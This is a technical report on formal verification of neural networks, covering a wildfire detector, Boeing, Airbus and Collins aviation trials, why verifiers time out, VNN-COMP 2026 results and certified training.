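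for all p in P, f(E(B(p))) ≥ τ,

where τ is a fixed confidence threshold. A proof for one background covers every permitted combination of position, blur and intensity. Unlike the first property, it guarantees a minimum confidence, so a detector cannot pass by being equally unsure about everything.

B leaves only a few inputs to vary, like the image generators in other benchmarks. A benchmark in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) similarly uses only 16 inputs for a distortion called a bias field.

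### Most of the blur queries timed out

Each blur query had a GPU and a limit of four hours. The table compares the results with those for brightness.

| | Brighter fire | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Varying inputs | 1 | 4 |
| Proved | 1,134 (56%) | 548 (27%) |
| Counterexample found | 877 (44%) | 212 (11%) |
| Timeout | 0 | 1,251 (62%) |
| Average time for a proof | 237 s | 8,014 s |
| Average time for a counterexample | 212 s | 43.5 s |

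The number of blur queries is uncertain. Refaeli and colleagues describe a subset of 1,698 backgrounds in their set-up but report 2,011 queries in their results, and the three outcomes add up to 2,011. The 313 backgrounds outside the subset may have been counted as timeouts, in which case 938 of 1,698 queries actually timed out. Either way, the verifier left more than half of the queries undecided.

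The paper's average solving time for all blur queries, 2,188 seconds, is misleading. It can be reproduced from the other figures:

548 × 8,013.98 + 212 × 43.50 ≈ 4,400,883 seconds

4,400,883 / 2,011 ≈ 2,188 seconds.

The timeouts are in the number of queries but add nothing to the total time, as if each had taken zero seconds. In fact each used its full four hours, or 14,400 seconds. Including them gives

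(4,400,883 + 1,251 × 14,400) / 2,011 ≈ 11,100 seconds,

or about 3.1 hours per query. This is five times the published average, and the whole set would take about 6,200 GPU-hours. For a team planning a similar trial, the larger figure is the one to budget for.

Part of the difficulty is the number of inputs. If a verifier has to cut each input's range into ten pieces, one input gives 10 cases and four inputs give 10,000. Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN chooses which input to split in order to limit the number of cases. Bound propagation gives a sloping lower bound on the output, and the verifier splits the input whose slope times range width is largest. Here the verifier must also compute bounds through the blur network before it reaches the detector.

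The successful proofs took more than two hours on average, over half the time limit, so a longer limit would probably have produced more of them. Counterexamples usually appeared within a minute or so, so the undecided queries are unlikely to have many that are easy to find, but harder ones may remain.

### How good is the blur model?

The 548 proofs cover the detector combined with B, but the requirement concerns the manufacturer's formula. Refaeli and colleagues tested B on examples not used for training and found errors below the sensor's noise floor, the level of random variation in its readings. They conclude that the errors are negligible.

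This is reasonable engineering evidence, but it leaves two gaps in the proof. The first is that checking sampled examples does not bound the error between them. For example, in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) describe a network that predicted the path of a simple system with a mean squared error of only 0.002 on validation data. When they tried to prove that its error never exceeded 0.1, they succeeded for 99.03% of the input region but found 29 counterexamples.

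The other gap is the comparison with sensor noise, because the blur query includes no noise. An error smaller than the noise is harmless only if the detector tolerates changes of that size, and nobody has proved that it does.

Both gaps would close if the team could prove that B is within some δ of the formula at every pixel and for every p in P. It could then add an unknown error e to the patch, with each of its 25 values between −δ and δ, and prove

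f(E(B(p) + e)) ≥ τ for all p and e.

The cases covered always include the exact patch, so the result would hold for the manufacturer's formula. But the query would then have 29 varying inputs instead of four, and with four it already times out too often.

Finding δ looks more manageable. Mathiesen and colleagues divide the input region into boxes and replace the known function in each box with a linear approximation whose error has a guaranteed limit. A verifier then compares the network with the approximation, and any box where the approximation is too crude is split. This method verified ten networks with three layers of 64 neurons and up to seven inputs, each in under 95 seconds on a desktop computer. The blur network is only slightly larger, but a tight δ or a sharply curved formula could make verification much slower. Refaeli and colleagues list verifying the blur network as future work.

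It may also be possible to do without a trained model. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), a framework for verifying camera-based aircraft landing, builds part of the camera model as a ReLU network with weights calculated from the camera's parameters. Another option is to give the verifier the manufacturer's formula. α,β-CROWN now supports exponentials, division and square roots, among other operations, which might be enough, depending on the formula.

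The blur model can also produce false counterexamples, but the team can detect these by replaying each one with the manufacturer's exact formula.

### What the engineers did with the results

Elbit's engineers analyse the counterexamples to find out which background textures or kinds of target cause the failures, then add similar examples to the training data and retrain the network. This is the clearest practical benefit of the project so far. A test set might have shown that the detector sometimes fails, but each counterexample gives the engineers a specific background and fire to investigate.

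The timeouts mainly lead to changes in the verification itself, such as different solver settings or input limits. If the team narrows the range of σ to make a proof succeed, it must show that no sensor in use falls outside the new limits. Unresolved queries may point to weak areas of the model, as Refaeli and colleagues suggest, but a query can also time out because the verifier's bounds are loose on a background that the detector handles well.

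Retraining to fix these failures could introduce false alarms, which neither property would detect. A network that reported a fire in every crop with full confidence would satisfy both. False alarms matter enough in this application that the wider firefighting system Elbit Systems describes in *Bringing Order to Wildfire Chaos with “FireShield”* sends aircraft with thermal cameras to confirm reported fires, partly to reduce them. A third property could require the network's confidence to stay low when a crop contains only background, under any change within the sensor's noise.

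Each retrained version also needs new proofs, which apply only to the sampled backgrounds. On a cluster that can run 100 queries at once, repeating the brightness queries would take a little over an hour. The blur queries would take about two and a half days, and if the present rate holds, most would still end without an answer.

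## What have the aircraft industry's own trials shown?

Boeing, Airbus and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace have each tried verification on their own networks, in four trials published between 2021 and 2024. The networks range from a landing aid with eight inputs to an object detector with almost 200,000. Boeing built its two networks for a research programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and Airbus describes both of its networks as prototypes.

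### Two image classifiers

The Boeing detector examines pictures taken as an aircraft approaches an obstacle. It is meant to recognise people and ground vehicles and report anything else as a novel object. It computes a score for each of the two known classes and reports a novel object when neither score reaches its threshold. Boeing left airplanes out of the training pictures so it could use them as novel objects in tests. With the thresholds Boeing chose, the false-alarm rate was 20% and the overall error rate was 30%.

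Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, checked this network's local robustness with Venus, a complete verifier that turns each query into a mixed-integer program. Each picture has 255 by 255 pixels in three colours, so the network has 195,075 inputs, and it has roughly 100,000 neurons. At first Venus ran out of memory or time while still writing the constraints. The team solved this by using the fact that each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the layer before. They then ran three queries on each of 20 correctly classified pictures, with a two-hour limit per query.

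| Largest change to each input | Proved | Counterexample found | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Going by the reported averages, the 60 queries took about 77 hours on a ten-core computer.

Kouvaros and colleagues conclude that the network is robust to changes of 0.0001, but this means very little for a digital camera. Cameras usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so if the network's inputs run from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change is 1/255, or about 0.004. A region of 0.0001 or even 0.001 around a stored picture therefore contains no other picture the camera could store. At 0.01, where each value can move by up to two steps, Venus did not prove the network robust for any picture. The team points out that Venus could settle the remaining pictures with more time, but nobody knows how much more,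 and some of them may have counterexamples.

Airbus started with a much smaller problem, classifying objects seen during taxiing. Its project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing, which ended in 2020, had collected video from 400 flights. For *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024), the company cut objects out of the taxiing videos and shrank each grey image from 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32. A network with about 8,000 ReLUs labels each image as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. It labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, and the team from Airbus and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem ran its verification queries on those.

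They considered three kinds of change:

- noise, which moves each pixel independently by up to ε;
- brightness, which moves all pixels together by up to β;
- contrast, which multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed grey level by a number between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

Checking brightness changes needs only one extra input, connected to every pixel with a weight of 1. Brightness combines easily with noise because both are added to the pixel values. Contrast multiplies the pixel values, so if the pixels could vary as well, the verifier would have to multiply two unknown numbers, which most verifiers cannot do. The team therefore built a separate network for each image to check contrast, and never combined contrast with noise.

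The verifier, Marabou, could prove robustness to large changes in brightness. Of the 1,097 images whose analysis finished in time, it proved 958 robust to any shift of up to half the brightness scale and found counterexamples for the other 139. Results for contrast were similar, with proofs for 1,103 of 1,145 images at γ = 0.1 and for 839 at γ = 0.5. Marabou proved far fewer images robust to noise. With ε = 0.05, it proved 235 of the 1,097 images robust, found counterexamples for 325, and did neither for the remaining 537. The paper's main chart shows only the proved share, about 21%, so a reader could mistake the other 79% for failures.

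At ε = 0.1 there were 829 counterexamples and 14 proofs, so the network is clearly sensitive to noise. Elboher and colleagues find the contrast with brightness reassuring, because engineers can reduce some camera noise but cannot control the weather or the time of day. However, brightening every pixel by 0.1 is one of the patterns that noise of up to 0.1 allows, so at equal limits the network had to be at least as robust to brightening as to noise, and the trial added only the size of the gap.

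The brightness formula also leaves out overexposure. It turns a pixel value of 0.7 into 1.2 when β is 0.5, whereas a real camera would record 1 and lose detail. Proofs with a large β therefore cover some images that cannot exist and omit washed-out ones.

### Letting one answer settle others

Elboher and colleagues wanted to check five noise levels combined with six brightness levels, or 30 combinations per image. They avoided most of these queries because a counterexample within narrow limits also applies to wider ones, and a proof for wide limits also covers narrower ones.

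Put the combinations on a grid, with noise increasing upwards and brightness to the right. The failures then fill the upper right and the proofs fill the lower left, with a border between them shaped like a staircase. The algorithm follows that border:

1. It starts at the top left, with the most noise (0.2) and no change in brightness.
2. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the property also fails everywhere to the right, so the algorithm fills in the rest of the row and moves down to the next noise level.
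3. If the verifier finds a proof, the property also holds everywhere below, so the algorithm fills in the rest of the column and moves right to the next brightness level.

With five rows and six columns, this should take at most ten queries, but the average was about 12, presumably because an undecided query settles none of its neighbours. The method still avoided 59% of the queries. Contrast has a single row of nine levels, and for it the team used binary search, trying a middle level first and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. This took about 3.4 queries per image and avoided 62%.

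The share of time saved may be smaller than the share of queries skipped. The algorithm can skip a query only when a neighbouring query has an answer, and the slowest queries are those that never produce an answer. Each query could run for up to 22,500 seconds, or more than six hours. For 48 images, the team reached its 80-hour limit for the whole grid.

The same shortcut would work with any verifier and any property that has an adjustable limit. For instance, a team that wants to know how much sensor error a controller tolerates can start in the middle of the plausible range instead of working up from zero.

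### A landing aid with eight inputs

Boeing's other network estimates the probability that a landing aircraft will collide with a vehicle on the ground. Many small airports have no control tower, so the pilot or an onboard system has to notice when a vehicle will be in the way. The network's inputs are quantities a pilot would recognise: the position, heading and speed of both the aircraft and the vehicle. If the estimated probability exceeds 0.75, the aircraft abandons the landing and makes another approach. Boeing trained the network, which has two hidden layers of 128 neurons, on simulated landings of a single-engine Cessna.

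The only technical obstacle was the final sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Venus does not support it. But a sigmoid never decreases, so Kouvaros and colleagues could move the threshold to the other side of it. The output reaches 0.75 exactly when the number entering the sigmoid reaches

ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.10.

Venus then answered every query in less than a second. The team tested 50 simulated situations that did not lead to a collision and 50 that did. In the safe ones, the network never gave a false alarm when each input changed by up to 1.5. In the dangerous ones, the network still gave the alarm under every change of up to 0.5 in 48 cases, and up to 1.5 in 45.

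A missing alarm is the more dangerous error, but these failures may not be errors. When the team changed one input at a time by up to 1, changing the vehicle's speed caused three failures and changing each of the other inputs caused one. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest that a slower vehicle may no longer be in the aircraft's way, in which case the alarm should stop and the property is wrong rather than the network. Running Boeing's simulator forward from each counterexample could have settled this, but the paper reports no such check.

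The limit is also hard to interpret, because the same ε applies to positions, headings and speeds, and the paper gives no units. An ε of 1.5 would be a turn of 86° if headings are in radians, but less than the width of a car if positions are in metres.

A later study of a different Boeing network, for avoiding collisions in flight, defined its properties by geometry instead, as Katz and colleagues had for ACAS Xu. Cofer (2023) summarises the Marabou results in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. If both aircraft are flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turns its aircraft away from the other, as it should. But if the other aircraft is approaching and has reached the minimum distance, the network does not turn its aircraft away, which Cofer classes as unintended behaviour. An engineer can act on this result directly, because the aircraft clearly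 should turn away.

### Attack first, then prove

The other Airbus trial concerns maintenance. Aircraft makers can calculate the stress in each part of an airframe from the loads on it, but the simulations take too long to run for every flight of every aircraft. Airlines therefore tend to maintain a whole fleet as if all its aircraft had been under similar stress. A neural network that quickly approximates the simulation, called a surrogate, would let them base each aircraft's maintenance schedule on its own history.

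Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, tested surrogates that take 216 loads and predict 81 stresses. Each has two hidden layers of 165 ReLUs, which works out at about 77,000 parameters. The property is that similar loads must produce similar stresses. When every load changes by up to 5% of its value, each predicted stress s may change by at most

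- 1, if s lies between −10 and 10;
- 5% of its size, otherwise.

Airbus engineers call this rule the "bow tie", after the shape of the permitted band. They used to check stability by trying random points around each test case, which was slow and left most of the 216-dimensional region unexplored.

The new procedure has three stages, each handling only the cases that the previous one left unresolved. Projected gradient descent first searches for a counterexample. CROWN, the fast method based on sloping bounds, then tries to prove the property. Finally, a mixed-integer solver decides the remaining cases. The table shows the results for 1,000 test cases on two of the networks, one trained for two epochs (passes through the training data) and the other for 500.

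| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by the attack | 442 in 10.7 s | 448 in 11.5 s |
| Proved by CROWN | 554 in 2.0 s | 529 in 1.9 s |
| Proved by the exact solver | 4 in 3.9 s | 23 in 307 s |
| All three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Exact solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The sequence was 16 times faster than the exact solver alone on the first network and 3.4 times faster on the second. The second figure is the better guide, since the first network was trained for only two epochs and nobody would use it. The better-trained network is harder to verify because CROWN leaves more cases open. Those 23 cases, 2.3% of the total, took 96% of the time.

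The order of the first two stages matters much less. CROWN needs only about 3.4 seconds for all 1,000 cases, so running it before the attack would save a few seconds on either network, assuming the attack takes about as long per case as before. That saving is a quarter of the total time on the two-epoch network and a negligible share on the 500-epoch network. It matters more that both stages run before the exact solver. Without the attack, the 500-epoch network took 827 seconds instead of 320, because the solver had to find the counterexamples itself.

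In both networks, the attack found every case that violated the property. The team could know this only because the later stages decided all the remaining cases, and the exact solver proved the property in every case that reached it. They also expect verification to get slower as the networks improve, because a quick attack will then settle fewer cases.

About 45% of the cases failed, even though Ducoffe and colleagues describe the property as very permissive. The bow-tie limit may partly explain this. A predicted stress of 10 is allowed to change by 1, but a stress of 11 is allowed to change by only 0.55, and the limit does not return to 1 until the stress reaches 20. The counterexamples occurred mostly above 10 and almost never below it.

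Even a perfectly accurate surrogate could break the rule. Suppose the stress in a part equals one load minus another. With loads of 100 and 80, the stress is 20 and may change by at most 1. But if the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the stress becomes 105 − 76 = 29, a change of 9. Airbus could find out how common this is by running the original simulation on a sample of the counterexamples. Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that looser limits are worth investigating.

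The industry also wants surrogates for quantities other than stress. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a tutorial on certifying such networks, uses the distance an aircraft needs to stop as its main example.

### Collins Aerospace and the regulator

Collins Aerospace did its trial with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU. In their project, ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), they examined whether formal verification could supply some of the evidence that EASA expects for machine learning. Their example was a convolutional network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings from recent sensor data, so that ground staff can replace the bearings at the right time.

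In 2022, Collins released three such networks, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, for VNN-COMP. According to Ladner and colleagues, the queries cover three types of property:

- In robustness queries, 2 to 16 of the inputs change by between 5% and 40%.
- In monotonicity queries, readings shift in one direction by between 5% and 20%.
- In if-then queries, the input ranges differ in width, which makes some queries harder than others.

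The engineers wanted properties that hold everywhere in the input space, but in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2024), Kirov, Rollini and colleagues replaced each of these global properties with a set of local ones around the points of a test dataset. The team left for future work both the experiments to support this shortcut and a mathematical bound on its error.

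They also combined two methods, in the opposite order from Airbus. They first tried to prove each property by over-approximating the network's possible outputs, then used simulation to search for counterexamples to the properties they could not prove. They did not use an exact solver at the end, so some properties could remain undecided.

According to EASA's summary, the April 2023 ForMuLA report concludes, with qualifications, that formal methods can help to show that a network is stable, robust and behaves as intended, and so help to meet several important certification objectives. The report does not recommend any particular tool, and it concludes that the tools need to scale better, especially to networks with many inputs. EASA's summary describes the bearing example as "concrete evidence" but does not give the number of properties proved, refuted or left open.

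EASA passed these findings to MLEAP, a larger research project on approving machine learning, which it ran with Airbus Protect and two other partners. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists the project's three test cases: transcribing air traffic control radio, avoiding collisions with ACAS Xu, and inspecting aircraft visually for maintenance. A verifier can handle ACAS Xu in minutes, whereas speech recognition has no obvious input region on which to state a property.

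The Collins networks have stayed in use the longest of any in the four trials. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) describes the public collection of trained networks, test data and scripts that generate properties. VNN-COMP still used the networks in 2026, so verifier developers have had several years to improve their tools on a problem that came from industry.

### Which queries got answers?

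The table compares the Boeing and Airbus results. It shows the widest limits for which the verifier still proved something, except for the runway classifier, where it shows one typical setting for each kind of change.

| Network and change | Inputs that vary | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing object detector, 0.001 per input | 195,075 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Boeing landing aid, 1.5 per input, collision cases | 8 | 45 | 5 | 0 |
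| Airbus runway classifier, noise of 0.05 | 1,024 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Airbus runway classifier, brightness of 0.5 | 1 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Airbus stress surrogate, 500 epochs, 5% per load | 216 | 552 | 448 | 0 |

The two rows for the runway classifier are the most informative because they use the same network and verifier. The verifier answered every query when only one input varied, even for a shift of half the brightness scale. It failed to answer almost half the queries when 1,024 inputs varied, even though the limit was a tenth as large. A couple of hundred inputs need not be a problem if the network is small, as with the stress surrogate, which has only 330 ReLUs.

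Cofer concludes that the first neural networks in critical avionics roles should have a few well-defined numerical inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum, which rules out images. Such networks often replace a conventional method only to save memory or computing time, as in ACAS Xu. Neural networks offer aircraft makers the most in vision, but Cofer expects vision networks to be the hardest to verify because they are large and their requirements are hard to write down.

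This makes the images in these trials an awkward test of the method. A result such as "robust to noise of 0.05" is precise, but no aircraft requirement contains that number. The bow tie and the 2,750-metre rule came from people who know the equipment. If either fails, they have something specific to discuss, even if they end up changing the rule.

### Did anyone change a design?

The Boeing trial seems to have ended with the analysis. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest adding counterexamples to the training data but report no retraining. Elboher and colleagues write that the Airbus runway classifier will not go into a product in its tested form, and that the company is developing more robust models, partly with the help of such analyses.

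Ducoffe and colleagues are the most specific about what they learned. Some of the 81 predicted stresses were much easier to push out of bounds than others, which showed the developers which outputs to investigate and lets later attacks start with the weakest ones. Training for longer did not help. The attack succeeded on 44.2% of cases after two epochs and 44.8% after 500, so the team began to build stability into the training objective.

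This is a real change to how Airbus develops a network, and it came mostly from the attack, the part of the verification procedure that takes the least computation. The attack alone found all the failures and showed which outputs were weak. The proofs showed the engineers that the other 55% of the cases needed no more attention. Neither Airbus paper includes a second round of queries on an improved network, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

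## Why do verifiers run out of time on larger networks?

The number of cases a verifier must check can double with every ReLU whose input sign it cannot determine, and larger networks tend to have more such ReLUs. In larger networks, the verifier's bounds are also looser and each case takes longer to compute. But at VNN-COMP 2026, one verifier proved every property tested on a network with 138 million parameters, yet failed to decide more than a third of the queries on networks nearly 2,000 times smaller.

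### From undecided ReLUs to a timeout

Bounding removes most of the cases that undecided ReLUs create, but the number of remaining cases can still grow quickly. In one experiment by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, ten rounds of splitting on a small digit classifier produced 49,888 cases, enough to cover every combination of 15 undecided ReLUs but not 16.

A VNN-COMP benchmark called Relusplitter isolates this effect. Its contributors take a network and rewrite it so that it computes the same function with more undecided ReLUs. The two-input network from the start of this report shows how such a rewrite can work. Its neuron p always equals s = x1 + x2, which lies between 0 and 2, so p needs no split. But p also equals

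ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(1 − s) + 1,

and both of these ReLUs are undecided. The network now has three undecided ReLUs instead of one, and up to eight cases instead of two, although no output has changed. On the 120 Relusplitter queries, Ladner and colleagues report that the two best tools decided all of them, while SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits, decided 52.

Depth makes matters worse because errors in the bounds multiply from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer that computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, where the inputs lie between −1 and 1. After two such layers, the first output is 2·x1, which lies between −2 and 2, but plain intervals give −4 to 4. After ten layers, the true range is −32 to 32 and the interval is −1,024 to 1,024. Sloping bounds would be exact here because these layers are linear. But in a real network, every undecided ReLU adds the error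 of its triangle, and later layers can magnify it. Looser bounds also make more ReLUs look undecided in the next layer, which adds cases as well as error.

The work per case also rises with depth. Before CROWN can draw a ReLU's triangle, it must bound that ReLU's input by substituting backwards through all the earlier layers. If all layers have the same width, doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the work.

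Varying more inputs has a similar effect to widening the region. If each input can change by ε, a first-layer neuron's value can move by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the inputs that vary. That sum can have a thousand terms when a thousand inputs vary, so the neuron is much more likely to cross zero than when only one input varies. This helps explain why Airbus's runway classifier was so much easier to verify for brightness than for noise.

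### Memory runs out too

Verifiers need far more memory than the networks they check. CROWN bounds an undecided ReLU from below with a line through the origin whose slope can be anything from 0 to 1. α,β-CROWN adjusts each slope to get the best bound, so it must store slopes for every neuron in every case it is working on. For the digit classifier of Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the weights took up 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB.

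Memory limits how many cases a graphics processor can bound at once. One classifier needed 212 MB for batches of 512 cases and 1,537 MB for batches of 4,096. A larger network needs more memory per case, so fewer cases fit in each batch and the same number of cases takes longer.

Giving a verifier more memory may only turn its out-of-memory failures into timeouts. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran several verifiers on public image classifiers. With 3 GB of memory, the verifier nnenum ran out on 746 of 2,500 queries about handwritten digits. With 30 GB it no longer ran out, but nearly nine in ten of those 746 queries timed out instead.

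### Operations that no finite split can settle

Splitting a ReLU once, at zero, removes all the error in its bounds, because each half of its graph is a straight line. Functions such as sigmoid and softmax are curved, so more splits narrow the gap between the function and its bounds but never close it.

Transformers have this problem in their central operation, attention. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention to set how much each patch influences the others, which involves multiplying numbers that are all computed from the image. If a and b both lie between −1 and 1, the best linear lower bounds on a·b allow a value of −1 at a = b = 0, where the true product is 0. Splitting the range of a in half cuts the largest error from 1 to 0.5, and splitting each half again cuts it to 0.25. Attention involves many such products, followed by a softmax.

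Activation functions with jumps also make verification difficult. Networks in the traffic-sign benchmark use the sign function, which outputs −1 or 1, to save memory and energy. Ladner and colleagues report that no tool proved any of the benchmark's 45 queries. The best tool found counterexamples for 36, and the other nine remain open.

### Why parameter count misleads

The table shows six benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2026, with the results of the winner and of PyRAT, which came third. The time limits are averages per query.

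| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Time limit | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1–150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 10 min | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
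| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | about 27 s | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

The easiest queries on VGG-16 allow only one pixel to change. The network's first layer slides 64 filters across the image, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, so one pixel affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 of that layer's 3.2 million outputs. The effect spreads in later layers, but if the change is small, most ReLU inputs keep their sign. Nearly all of the network then behaves like one fixed linear function, so its 138 million parameters require memory and multiplication time but add few cases for the verifier to check.

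In the vision transformer queries, all 3,072 inputs can vary at once, by up to 1/255 each, and they pass through attention. These transformers are tiny for image recognition, but the queries are much harder.

The comparison isn't controlled. VGG-16 queries had twelve times as long to finish. The vision transformer set also leaves out the easiest queries, because its contributors removed every image for which a CROWN-like method could prove robustness. Some VGG-16 queries vary all 150,528 inputs, but the benchmark's description doesn't give the number of such queries or the size of the variation. Even allowing for the differences in time limits and selection, parameter count is a poor predictor of difficulty. The drone benchmark has 275 parameters, and PyRAT, which decided every ACAS Xu query, could decide only a tenth of the drone queries.

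On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than the winner. This result needs caution because the benchmark's contributors had already removed images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound answers. ACT's method may be much better than the winner's, but results on these queries aren't enough to establish that.

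### What the 2026 scores say

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 queries across 24 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are small enough to finish in a working day, but the sentence filter safeNLP has 1,080 queries, almost a third of the total. The last column excludes safeNLP.

| Tool | Decided | Share | Share without safeNLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 91% |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 88% |
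| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 71% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 73% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% | 32% |

The gap between SuperSimple and the winner roughly measures how much splitting, tighter bounds and tuning add. The gap is larger than it looks from the table's first two columns, because SuperSimple does well on safeNLP's 4,000-parameter networks and poorly on most others.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Vibecheck came within 56 queries of a verifier that has been under development for years.

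α,β-CROWN left 209 queries without a correct answer. Of these, 190 come from five sets of image-classification queries, including the vision transformers. Its failures are therefore concentrated in the kind of network that most needs help. Networks with a few physical inputs are in much better shape. In 2017 some of the ACAS Xu queries took days. Three tools now decide all 186 within two minutes each, and α,β-CROWN typically needs about two seconds.

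Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a smaller contest, with seven ranked tools and 16 benchmarks in the main track. α,β-CROWN won then too, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Progress from one year to the next is harder to measure, because the benchmarks change every year and the totals can't be compared directly. The organisers have suggested adding a fixed set of benchmarks to track progress.

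### Why a new network may do much worse

α,β-CROWN's score of 94% may not carry over to queries about a new industrial network, because the competition's queries are not a random sample. Some of the ways people chose them raise the score, and others lower it.

A benchmark needs votes from at least half of the participants to enter the main track, and a network that no tool can read is unlikely to win many votes. Teams also propose benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24.

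The rules limit network size indirectly, because the time limits of all the queries in a benchmark are supposed to total no more than six hours. Elbit's blur queries each had four hours, so a benchmark with that limit per query could contain only one. Contributors respond by choosing networks that tools can handle in minutes. The CIFAR-100 set, for example, keeps only two of the four networks it had in 2022, both medium-sized.

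The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks exclude queries that simple bound propagation could prove, which makes them harder. Verifiers would score higher on an unfiltered set of images for the same networks.

Tuning probably matters most to a newcomer. Developers know the competition's networks and types of property in advance and can adjust their tools to them, although in 2025 they had to fix their settings before seeing the final queries. König instead tested verifiers as an outsider would, with default settings and an hour per query, on 79 image classifiers from the research literature. The tools date from about 2022, so the absolute numbers are old, but the pattern is instructive:

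- α,β-CROWN decided 90% of the queries about ReLU networks for handwritten digits, and 73% of those about ReLU networks for small colour photographs.
- BaDNB, a less well-known verifier, decided 48% and 93%.
- On the colour photographs, each of five verifiers without GPU support failed on at least 1,400 of 2,500 queries with an error rather than a timeout, mostly because of the structure of the network.

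No verifier was best in every test, so a team whose verifier runs out of time should try a second one before changing the network. In König's tests on colour photographs, two verifiers given half the time each decided 963 queries between them, while the better of the two decided 915 with the full time.

The wildfire detector is the clearest example of how a single success rate can mislead. The same tool decided every brightness query on it but only 38% of the blur queries. A team can get a better forecast by running SuperSimple, which needs no licence or tuning, on a few dozen of its own queries. If SuperSimple decides most of them, a stronger tool can probably decide the rest.

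### Training the network to be verifiable

A team that controls the training can make the network easier to verify by using certified training, which includes the verifier's bounds in the training loss.

Ordinary training reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. Certified training also considers a box of width ε around each example. It uses interval bounds to compute an upper limit on the loss anywhere in that box, and it reduces this limit too. In the version that Gowal and colleagues introduced, the quantity to reduce is

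κ·(ordinary loss) + (1 − κ)·(upper limit on the loss).

Training starts with κ = 1 and a tiny box, then gradually lowers κ to 0 and grows the box to full size. The weights gradually change so that the intervals become tight and fewer ReLUs remain undecided. A newer method, MTL-IBP, replaces the ordinary loss with the loss at the worst point that an attack can find in the box.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, observe that the resulting networks generally perform far worse on unaltered data than ordinary ones. Kaulen's benchmark for VNN-COMP 2026 gives figures for this. He trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share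 that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
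| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Networks trained in the ordinary way correctly classify well over 90% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset. Certified training at ε = 8/255 lowers that accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, too large a loss for most products, and robustness can still be proved for only about a third of the images.

In the first two rows, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the normal one (60.3% against 66.0%), but this may reflect the verifier's limits rather than the network's. The verifier timed out on 14.3% of the wide network's images. If all the undecided images were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the normal one 72.6%.

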